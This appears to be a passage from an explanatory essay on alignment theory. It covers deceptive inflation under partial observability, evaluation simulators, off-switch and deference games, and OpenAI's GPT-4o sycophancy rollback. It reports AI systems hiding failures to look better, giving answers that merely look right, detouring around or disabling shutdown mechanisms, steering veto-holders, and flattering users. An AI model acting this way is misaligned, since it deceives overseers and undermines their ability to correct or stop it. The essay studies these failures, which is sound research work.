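With these numbers, hiding errors looks best whenever p_hide is below 83%. So a user who thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried is not suspicious enough.

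### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate two kinds of misjudgement. The overestimation error of a sequence s is max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and its underestimation error is max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). They compare the trained policy with a truly optimal one.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the optimal policy's. In the table, when p_hide is 50%, hiding errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 1 to 2.

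A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is smaller than the optimal policy's but its true value, J, is lower. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of success and the user is very suspicious, with p_hide at 90%. Skipping the installation would be best, with a true value of 0, but the user would take the silence as a sign of a hidden failure and value it at −5.4. Trying openly has a true and apparent value of −3.8. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because skipping it would look like hiding a failure.

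Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave Filan household examples in the podcast episode *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play might sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he might carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents notice him working, which is overjustification because he takes longer and interrupts their television.

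Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur when the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The reason is that, for any policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have either more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

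The definitions do not refer to the agent's intentions, so, as Emmons explained, they cover behaviour an agent finds by trial and error without modelling the user's mind. They also depend on comparison with an optimal policy. Filan pointed out that if the optimal policy gives the user a lot of information, a policy that gives her less might count as deceptive. Lang and colleagues had considered allowing other reference policies, but Emmons thought the theorem would probably not hold for them. Filan also suggested that a developer looking for faults might welcome some overjustification, since it keeps her better informed.

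### What remains ambiguous when beliefs are known

A learner that knows the overseer's beliefs can try to work backwards from her verdicts to the true returns. Lang and colleagues determine how far this can succeed, given unlimited comparisons. A return function G̃ fits all the comparisons exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant and does not affect which policy is best. The set ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each belief the overseer might form. The set im Γ contains the return functions that come from adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets the *ambiguity*. The comparisons identify G up to a constant only if the ambiguity contains only zero.

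In the CUDA example, the overlap contains more than zero. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to discard errors. Suppose the user thinks, when she sees a success, that there is a 10% chance the agent used the trick. Her score of 7 fits a return of 7 in both cases, but it also fits a return of 70 with the trick and 0 without it. A system that adopted the second pair of returns would always use the trick.

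This test can also fail to rule out D. If the overseer considers only sequences that would have produced what she saw possible, all of those sequences have the same apparent value, so averaging their apparent values gives the same score as averaging their true ones. For example, when p_hide is 50%, returns of 0 for skipping CUDA and −6 for a hidden failure average −3, and so do returns of −3 for both. Ruling out D therefore takes both knowledge of her beliefs and a further restriction on the objectives, such as requiring returns to be sums of rewards for individual states.

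This requirement is sufficient in Lang and colleagues' second example, where the agent installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default, a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The agent can request a detailed log, but the user would rather not read one. If the learner knows the user's beliefs, it can identify the true returns from her comparisons. A standard learner, however, will choose the detailed log if she is too doubtful that no output means success.

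Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated user. They gave the learner the user's exact probability of choosing each option instead of a sample of the user's choices.

| Package and user's belief about silence | Standard learner | Learner that knows her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors |
| CUDA, 90% hidden failure | tries openly, though success is unlikely | skips it (optimal) |
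| NumPy, 90% successful installation | skips it | installs with the default log (optimal) |
| NumPy, 10% successful installation | installs with a detailed log | installs with the default log (optimal) |

In the first row, the remaining ambiguity led to the wrong choice. The theory left ambiguity in the second row too, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. These tests support the calculations, but they did not involve real overseers or language models.

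A learner will seldom know an overseer's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But the learner might do worse by modelling the overseer's beliefs than by ignoring them if there is ambiguity, because maximising some of the return functions that fit her feedback leads to even worse behaviour than maximising J_obs. The method is also impractical for complex tasks, since it needs a probability for every possible sequence of states given every possible log. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not hold beliefs that detailed.

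### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about a limited number of *features*, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. Each feature's weight shows how much the overseer likes or dislikes it. A program's true value is the weighted sum of its features. The overseer's score uses the same weights but applies them to the features she believes are present. In the main theory, she can state this score as a number.

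One of their examples concerns code with a vulnerability that the reviewer doesn't notice. Suppose the reviewer's objective gives vulnerability a weight of −5, syntax errors −2, simplicity 1 and validity 3. A second objective differs only in giving vulnerability a weight of +5.

| Program | Features she believes it has | Score with −5 | Score with +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | syntax error 1, validity 1 | 1 | 1 |
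| P2 | simplicity 1, validity 1 | 4 | 4 |
| P3 | syntax error 3, validity 2 | 0 | 0 |
| P4, with an unnoticed vulnerability | validity 1 | 3 | 3 |
| P5, with a vulnerability she notices | vulnerability 1, validity 1 | −2 | 8 |

The first four programs cannot distinguish the two objectives. Her verdicts on them can't either, if she accepts any program that scores at least 2. A system that adopted the second objective would add vulnerabilities on purpose. A system that assumed she had noticed the flaw in P4 would make a different mistake, because her score of 3 would suggest that she gives vulnerabilities a weight of 0.

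P5 is a distinguishing proposal. Her score of −2 for it shows that the weight is −5, so the system can correct the value of P4 from 3 to −2. She still doesn't know about the flaw in P4, but the system can infer that she overlooked it and how much she would have minded.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the value of anything the system might do. A model is complete if the true features of every possible outcome can be built by adding and subtracting combinations of features that the overseer believed she saw. This condition allows her to miss some vulnerabilities but requires her to notice at least one.

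The system also needs to know her features and beliefs, which is hard because people cannot list everything they consider. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with *covering* models. One model covers another if it can reproduce every pairing of true values and feedback that the other allows. If a covering model is complete, any weights in it that fit the feedback give the correct values, even if the model differs from how the overseer thinks. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so completeness is harder to achieve.

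They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The overseer wants the hand to press the button, but she looks from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower one. If the system assumes that mirror-image positions are equally good and that only pressing can earn a reward, her feedback identifies her objective. Without the first assumption, the system could add 1 to the value of pressing in one position and subtract 1 in its mirror image, and her feedback would stay the same because she cannot tell the two apart.

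### Building a belief model from a language model

Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to find a covering model in practice. Developers give a capable model a full record of what happened and use its internal activations as the features. They give a second model only what the overseer saw, and its activations stand for the features she believes to be present. They fit weights to the second model's activations so that the weighted sum matches her scores, then apply the same weights to the first model's activations and train the system on the result.

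For the second model, they suggest three possibilities:

- The same model, if the overseer merely lacks information that nobody could infer from what she saw.
- The same model with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator, or with extra training to that end.
- An earlier version from the model's training, which might have some of the same blind spots as a person.

The first would suit the supervisor who cannot see the order record. Developers would learn the weights from drafts alone and then score each draft together with its record. In ordinary training on human feedback, the reward model would receive the record from the start and would learn that wrong dates are acceptable.

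The proposal assumes that a weighted sum of the activations can express each of the overseer's concepts. Lang and Forré cite evidence that language models represent many human concepts this way. They are less sure that a model can imitate a person's beliefs internally. Researchers have found that a model's activations sometimes indicate that a statement is true even when the model answers that it is false, so a model that answers like a mistaken evaluator may still represent the truth.

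Completeness could also fail because of D. A capable model may have separate features for whether a reply is accurate and whether it looks accurate to people. If the second model imitates the overseer perfectly, the two features always match in what she sees, so we cannot tell from her scores which one should get the weight. The fitted weights could then reward replies for looking accurate, as standard training does.

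Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and did not test it. They prove results only for models that cover the overseer's beliefs exactly, and leave a theory of approximate covering to future work. The guarantee is also weaker when overseers give feedback as choices, because choices determine scores only up to a constant, which can distort the inferred values if activations are unnormalised.

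### The evaluation simulator

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a system that answers questions about facts its evaluator may be unable to observe. An honest answer is the one the system considers most probable. The evaluator makes her best guess, and the system scores 1 if its answer matches hers and 0 otherwise. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer she would believe, so it follows D.

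The first main result, Theorem 5.1, is that if evaluators make *learnable mistakes* during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system sees, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable true answer. The supervisor's mistakes about delivery dates are learnable, because an assistant with the order record can predict when she will think a wrong date is correct.

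Unpredictable mistakes do not have this effect unless the supervisor makes them more than half the time. If she overlooks 40% of wrong dates at random, her most probable judgement of each date is still correct, so an honest answer earns the most on average. At 60%, a dishonest answer earns more. Even at 40%, the assistant could learn to answer dishonestly if it could tell which dates she would overlook, for instance because she reads long drafts less carefully.

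Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who is always right during training but wrong in some other situation. If training does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. For example, the supervisor might have the order record during training but not afterwards. A and D would then imply the same verdict on every training draft, and the assistant could follow either one once the supervisor lost access to the record.

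### How much the definitions contribute

Much of Theorem 5.1 follows from the definition of "robustly capable". An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible average reward in every situation considered, and here it earns reward by matching the evaluator's answers. An honest agent loses some reward wherever the evaluator's mistakes are predictable, so it doesn't meet the definition. If the evaluator is wrong about 4% of questions, an honest and fully informed assistant earns 96% of the maximum.

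The theorem therefore shows that perfect honesty and maximum approval are incompatible, but it does not show that actual training reaches the maximum. Training could stop at 96% approval, or produce a system that is honest about some of the remaining 4% and not the rest. The theorem does show that the incentive favors dishonesty, since an honest assistant can gain more approval only by repeating the overseer's mistakes.

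It also matters which situations the definition includes. The detailed version of the theorem requires optimal behaviour in training situations, and its proof concerns the answers the agent gives there, so an agent could copy the supervisor's mistakes about delivery dates and still answer honestly about subjects that never came up in training. If the definition instead requires optimal reward in every possible situation, the agent must match the evaluator everywhere, but this assumes something about how the agent generalises.

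The proof also has a gap. The answer is dishonest only if the agent believes something else, and to show this the proof relies on another theorem. That theorem applies only when the agent's information determines the true answer with certainty, a condition that Theorem 5.1 does not state. It therefore does not cover an assistant that is 60% sure a date is wrong. The gap can probably be closed for an agent with an exact causal model of its environment, because such an agent would assign the right probabilities even when unsure. However, the paper takes its result about causal models from Richens and Everitt, and that result requires near-optimal behaviour under many changes to the environment, beyond those in training.

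In Theorem 5.2, training is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Given this definition, the conclusion follows almost directly once the honest agent and the simulator both earn full reward. The theorem gives no estimate of how likely training is to produce the simulator.

The theorem does not fully support the abstract's broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. A training method might depend only on behaviour and still favour honest answers, perhaps because the rule behind them is easier to learn. Such a method would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply to it. But developers would need a reason to believe that their method favoured honest answers, and high training scores would not be evidence of this, since the simulator would earn them too.

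### Modelling beliefs, discarding verdicts or giving more information

Modelling the supervisor's beliefs removes D's initial advantage. An assistant that knows she cannot see the order record expects her to accept wrong dates even if she holds A, so her acceptances leave the odds between A and D unchanged. Her verdicts do not favour A either, because D refers to whatever looks accurate to her and so fits them by construction. Preferring A therefore requires assuming that she cares about what happens to the customer and not just about how replies look to her.

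The belief model must also account for all the errors hidden from her. If it accounts for only three quarters of them, the rest still appear in 1% of drafts. D then still reaches odds of 130,000 to 1, but after 400 drafts instead of 100.

Another option is to discard verdicts on drafts she could not check. This also restores the original odds, but someone has to recognise those drafts, as with the flag for biased feedback that Gaikwad proposes. The remaining verdicts are all correct, and A and D fit them equally well, as in Theorem 5.2. How the system behaves on the other drafts then depends on how it generalises. Lang and Forré cite work by Hase and colleagues (2024) in which language models generalised from easy STEM questions to hard ones. This is encouraging, but it does not show what a system will do when a false answer would win more approval.

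Discarding verdicts can also remove information that a belief model could use. If the reviewer can never check code for vulnerabilities, discarding leaves no verdicts about them, and the system cannot learn how much she minds them. She may still be able to judge a few planted vulnerabilities that someone points out to her, like the one in P5.

The most direct remedy is to show overseers more. If the supervisor sees the order record, she rejects wrong dates, and A and D agree on those drafts. The assistant may still adopt D, but this does less harm because fewer errors can look right to her. If the record reveals only three quarters of the hidden errors, the assistant will still come to favour D, but it will take four times as many drafts. Full records are expensive to read, however, and Lang and colleagues point to research by Mallen and Belrose on dividing a budget between costly judgements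 with full information and cheap ones with partial information.

AI systems can help find the relevant information. Lang and Forré cite a study by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which model-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also cite debate experiments in which optimising AI debaters for persuasiveness made human judges better at identifying the truth.

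Such help creates a new problem when the system under review supplies the information. Lang and colleagues exclude this case from their model by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Suppose the supervisor cannot open the order record, so the assistant tells her what it contains. If she usually believes the assistant, she will approve an incorrect summary just as she approved a wrong date, and training on her verdicts will reward summaries she finds believable.

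## When to defer to an overseer whose veto may be mistaken

So far the assistant has treated verdicts as evidence of what its supervisor wants. A verdict can also determine whether a draft is sent. While the assistant is unsure of her objective, it can send a draft immediately, drop it, or ask for her verdict and send it only if she accepts. Since she sometimes vetoes good drafts and accepts bad ones, the assistant may do better by not asking.

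### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses when a robot should defer to a human who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain about U, the value of its planned action to her. It can act immediately, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. Acting immediately includes any way of bypassing her, such as disabling the switch.

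If the human knows U and never errs, she allows the action exactly when U is positive. Compared with the better of the robot's other two options, waiting then gains

min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

If the overseer's verdict is always correct, the robot's expected gain from waiting for it is the smaller of two amounts: the benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the harm it would risk by acting. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never the worse choice. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might also harm, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan has a reason to wait.

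Deferring to the human helps the robot only if the human's decision depends on U, the value of the action. If the human were as likely to veto a good action as a bad one, waiting for the decision would give the robot no information about U, and the robot would do at least as well by following its own best guess.

### An overseer with a known error rate

Suppose a draft is worth +1 if it meets the supervisor's objective and −1 if it does not, and the assistant gives it a probability p of being good. Sending it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. A supervisor with error rate η accepts a good draft with probability 1 − η and a bad one with probability η. Deferring to her is therefore worth

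p(1 − η) − (1 − p)η = p − η

Deferring beats sending when η is below 1 − p, and beats dropping when η is below p.

| Chance that the draft is good | Sending | Deferring, η = 0.05 | Deferring, η = 0.2 | Deferring, η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

If p is the probability that sending the draft is right, an assistant that sends it is wrong with probability 1 − p. The assistant should therefore defer to its supervisor only if she is less likely to be wrong than that. At p = 0.6, it should defer to any supervisor who errs less than 40% of the time, and at p = 0.9, only to one who errs less than 10% of the time.

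Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Deferring is worthwhile only if a veto would change the assistant's mind. At p = 0.9, the odds that the draft is good are 9 to 1. A veto from a supervisor with an error rate of η = 0.2 lowers them to 2.25 to 1, so the draft is still probably good and obeying her would be a mistake. If η = 0.05, a veto lowers the odds to about 0.5 to 1, so the draft is probably bad and the assistant should defer.

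The assistant has more reason to ask when a bad draft would do more harm. If sending a bad draft loses 4 instead of 1, the assistant at p = 0.9 should defer to anyone who errs less than 31% of the time. The supervisor's time is a reason to ask less. If each request takes time worth 0.15 and a bad draft again loses 1, the assistant at p = 0.9 should not ask even a flawless supervisor, because deferring is worth 0.75 and sending is worth 0.8.

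Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a human whose errors follow the Boltzmann model, with noise ω. The robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The σ² term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The |μ| term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. With μ = 1 and ω = 1, waiting is worse than acting by 0.13 if σ is 1, but better by 0.21 if σ is 2.

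A veto is not worth having when a car is driving a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible.

### How confidence ends deference

As verdicts accumulate, p moves towards 0 or 1 and the assistant has less reason to ask. Suppose A and B are equally probable at first, and a draft satisfies only A. When the supervisor's verdicts favour A by one verdict, the posterior probability of A is 1 − η, so sending and deferring are equally good. With a lead of two, the assistant sends such drafts without asking. This holds for any error rate between 0 and 1/2, because a more reliable supervisor also makes the assistant confident sooner.

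An assistant that also valued what the overseer's verdicts could teach it for later drafts would keep asking her for longer. It would still stop eventually, because the value of learning more shrinks as p approaches 1, while the harm from her mistaken vetoes does not.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove a more general result. They wanted to model human error more realistically than *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which an irrational human always picks the worse option. In their model, a human first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options, some of them mistaken, and the robot uses these choices to estimate her utilities. The robot then considers replacing the status quo with a new option and decides whether to defer to her.

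If the human sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty about her utilities, deferring is never optimal. A robot that is certain but wrong will therefore not defer either. Some uncertainty is necessary for deferring to a fallible human, but it is not sufficient. For example, a robot that is 90% sure its action is good (p = 0.9) should not defer to a human who errs 20% of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred, because it treated its best estimate as certain. Three other robots, which used different approximations of the full posterior, made similar decisions to one another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid models that give only point predictions, such as standard neural networks.

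Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot performed best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible.

### When the intended objective is missing

A confident assistant can reasonably stop asking if its list of candidate objectives is complete, but if the intended objective is missing, the same calculation can remove the veto when the assistant needs it most. For example, the supervisor described earlier never errs and wants replies that are both accurate and pleasing. An assistant that considers only A, B and C might, by chance, come to favour A over B by 2,000 to 1 and estimate her error rate at 25%.

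The assistant writes an accurate but displeasing reply. It values sending the reply at 0.999 and deferring at 0.75, so it sends the reply without asking. The reply is actually worth −1, and the supervisor would have vetoed it. Even if the assistant had asked, her veto would only have lowered the odds to about 700 to 1, because the assistant would have counted it as another of her mistakes. Once it stops asking about such replies, it no longer receives the verdicts that could correct it.

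Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this problem in simulations. At each step, a human orders a particular action, with Boltzmann errors, and the robot decides whether to obey. Each action has several features, and the robot uses past orders to estimate how much weight the human gives each one. If the robot considers the right features, the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

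Robots whose model of what people want lacked some relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary, but in the long run they still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

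An assistant with the wrong model of its supervisor's objective can end up never following a particular order. Suppose the supervisor can order a discount of 0%, 10% or 20%, and she wants 10%. If the assistant assumes that her objective is a fixed weight multiplied by the size of the discount, no weight makes 10% the single best choice. The best choice is 20% if the weight is positive and 0% if it is negative, so the assistant will overrule her however often she orders 10%.

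Milli and colleagues use this kind of failure as a sign that the robot's features are wrong. Their robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it fits its weights to that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the ordered action. A robot with the right features would nearly always choose it. If the check fails too often, the robot always obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

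The test is weaker for accept or reject verdicts, because a single verdict usually fits some candidate. Every verdict from the supervisor who wants both qualities fits A or B, so it would pass the test. The assistant would have to look for a pattern in her supposed mistakes instead.

### Letting the overseer choose the action

A system can also hand over the whole decision when it is unsure. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Vanessa Kosoy, studies an agent that may at any time let an advisor choose its action. The advisor knows the environment and the objective, and the agent, which knows neither, sees what the advisor does. The environment may contain *traps*, mistakes that permanently destroy much of the attainable value, so the agent cannot safely learn by trying everything.

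The advisor may make mistakes, but the worse a mistake is, the rarer it must be. Let ℓ be the loss from an action, on a scale where 1 is the most that all future rewards could be worth. The advisor may take that action at most exp(−βℓ) times as often as her most frequent action, where a higher β means a more rational advisor. Suppose β is 1,000 and the agent's planning horizon is about 1,000 rounds. An action that wastes one round's full reward has a loss of about 0.001, so the advisor may take it up to 37% as often as her most frequent action. A trap that destroys half of all future value has a factor of exp(−500), so she practically never falls into it.

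The agent delegates when no action has an expected loss, according to its current beliefs, below

1 / (β t^(1/3))

When t and β are both 1,000, this is 0.0001, a tenth of one round's reward. The threshold is lower when the advisor is more rational, so the agent delegates more readily.

A reader's comment under the post explains the exponent. When the agent acts alone, it loses at most the threshold per round, or about t^(2/3)/β over t rounds. It delegates in at most about t^(2/3) rounds and loses about 1/β in each, for the same total. Both losses shrink to zero as t grows only if β grows faster than t^(2/3), which Kosoy assumes. Under this assumption, an agent that uses Bayes' rule gets ever closer to the best achievable value as t grows. If β equals t, the losses are on the order of t^(−1/3), or 10% for 1,000 rounds and 1% for a million, ignoring constant factors.

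The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, so it gives no protection when the true objective is missing from them. It also allows for events that corrupt the advisor, such as manipulation by the agent, but only if the advisor, while still uncorrupted, avoids them as though the agent would take the worst possible actions afterwards. Kosoy considers this condition much too strong.

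If only one of ten possible replies is acceptable, an advisor who writes the reply herself shows which one it is, while a supervisor who rejects a draft rules out one reply and leaves nine. However, the advisor's action does not directly show how bad the other replies would have been, whereas the assistant can get a supervisor's verdict on any of them.

Verdicts also protect against traps less well than an advisor's choices do. The advisor keeps the agent out of a trap by not choosing it, but a supervisor has to recognise the trap when the assistant proposes it. If she accepts 1% of disastrous drafts, she will probably have accepted at least one after judging 70 of them. To give comparable protection, her error rate would have to fall exponentially as the harm increased.

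### Obeying a veto regardless of the estimate

These results suggest that a system should obey a veto however reliable it thinks the overseer is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) supports this with a worked example. A robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error makes the robot calculate the risky route's value as 2 + 52θ instead. A robot with this error takes the risky route whatever the human orders. In the 5% of cases where the robot has the error and θ is 1, it loses 50. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the game's maximum gain of 2.

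A shutdown button does not help if the robot treats the human's command only as evidence about θ, because a faulty robot calculates that continuing is better for both values of θ. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe route and press the button if the robot disobeys. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9.

Always deferring loses value when the system's estimates are right. At p = 0.9 and η = 0.2, deferring is worth 0.7 and sending is worth 0.8, so always deferring loses 0.1 per draft. But suppose there is also a probability m that the intended objective is missing from the list and the draft is bad. In that case, sending is worth −1 and deferring is worth −0.2. Always deferring is then better on average if m is above 11%, or above 1.2% if the draft would do ten times as much harm in that case.

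An assistant that knew m could include it in p and would then defer by its own calculation. But it would have to estimate m with the same model that may be faulty, which is the argument for a fixed rule. Carey makes this objection to the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Whenever the human orders the good action, the robot predicts her order perfectly, so it passes the test. From then on, it performs the bad action.

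*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a system that learns a human's objective, rather than following a fixed rule, will reliably respect her requests to shut down. Two of the conditions are that she never asks for a shutdown when none is needed and that the system knows everything she has observed. An overseer who makes mistaken vetoes does not meet the first condition.

A fixed rule of obeying vetoes works best when stopping is harmless. Dropping a draft does little harm, but a car that stops on a motorway because a child pressed a button puts its passengers in danger. A system may also avoid the veto, as in another of Carey's games, where the faulty robot takes a detour around the only place where the button works. Rewarding shutdown can make even a working robot shut down for no reason. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have earned, its behaviour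 depends on whether the detour slightly lowers or raises its total reward.

Carey prefers a small, separately verified module that carries out shutdown commands even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system should also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving shutdown instructions *lexical priority*. The system ranks its options by how well they follow the instruction and uses the task only to break ties. A large bonus for obedience would be weaker, because a valuable enough task could outweigh it. But the system must still recognise the instruction correctly, and Carey's robot with the confused actions might not.

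A system can obey every veto and still make vetoes less likely. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent that treats its objective as settled will see a possible veto as an obstacle, even if that objective is human welfare. It can reduce the chance of a veto without harming anyone, by influencing the few people who hold that power. For example, an assistant could obey its supervisor every time but describe its drafts in a way that gives her no reason to object. Clark accepts that a system uncertain about its objective would prefer to keep the veto, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational.

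Current systems do not reliably obey even explicit instructions to stop. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what the user writes.

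## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on these verdicts to its training. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

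OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

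### What changed in training

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The model's final behavior depends on the signals' relative weights.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, may together have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what that signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

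Changes that look harmless separately can combine to push a model towards flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one. The new signal from ratings favours the flattering reply by 0.15, and another change favours it by 0.10. The candid reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.05 and training pushes the model towards it.

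The two accounts don't make clear how new the ratings were as a training signal. The first describes them as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, while the second calls the reward signal additional. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. He considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

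### Why the tests did not stop the release

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

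The A/B test was a poor check on the ratings because it counted ratings too, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give too many thumbs-ups to flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will also do well in a test that counts them. If a sound update and a flattering one each have a 90% chance of passing, a pass doesn't change the odds that the update is flattering. If testers sense a problem with 60% of flattering updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease triples the odds that the update is flattering, even if they can't say what is wrong.

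After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities. It did not promise in either account to stop training on ratings.

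### What a thumbs-up can mean

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about her plan to open a café, and the plan leaves out the rent. She might give a thumbs-up to replies that help her or to replies that please her. If she wants help, her verdict also depends on whether she rates the reply immediately or after seeing how the café does.

| Reply | Wants help, rates at once | Wants help, rates later | Wants to be pleased |
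|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the missing rent and offers a fix she likes | up | up | up |
| Praises the plan and misses the rent | up | down | up |
| Says the café will lose money, and convinces her | up | up | down |
| Says the café will lose money, and fails to convince her | down | up | down |

A thumbs-up on the first reply fits both objectives. An immediate thumbs-up on the second does too, because a user who wants help does not yet know that the praise was wrong. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards replies that look helpful. The same preference for approval arises when overseers see only part of what happened. With so many users, some will also want help and others reassurance, and pooling their ratings hides the difference.

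Later outcomes can help distinguish the objective of helping users from that of pleasing them, if the outcomes measure whether the answer helped. ChatGPT could ask a user a month later whether its advice had held up, or a coding assistant could check whether its program ran. A user's return to ChatGPT is weaker evidence, since people return to a service that pleases them as well as to one that helps.

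Experts could check a sample of rated replies and mark which ones missed a serious problem. The company could then estimate how often users approve of bad advice. It could correct the reward even though the experts' marks would not show whether those users were deceived or wanted praise.

OpenAI could also deliberately show some users accurate but unwelcome replies. Suppose such a reply convinces users who want help, and wins their approval, 30% of the time, while users who want to be pleased approve it 5% of the time. A thumbs-up then multiplies the odds that the user wants help by 6. A thumbs-down divides them by only about 1.4, because most users who want help also reject the reply at first. A model trained on ratings will write these informative replies less and less often.

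*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to add something like the expert's check to existing data. The model rated whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each of two replies endorsed it. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between replies from different models, the preferred reply was the more validating one in 28.4% of cases and the less validating one in 19.8%. The rest were ties.

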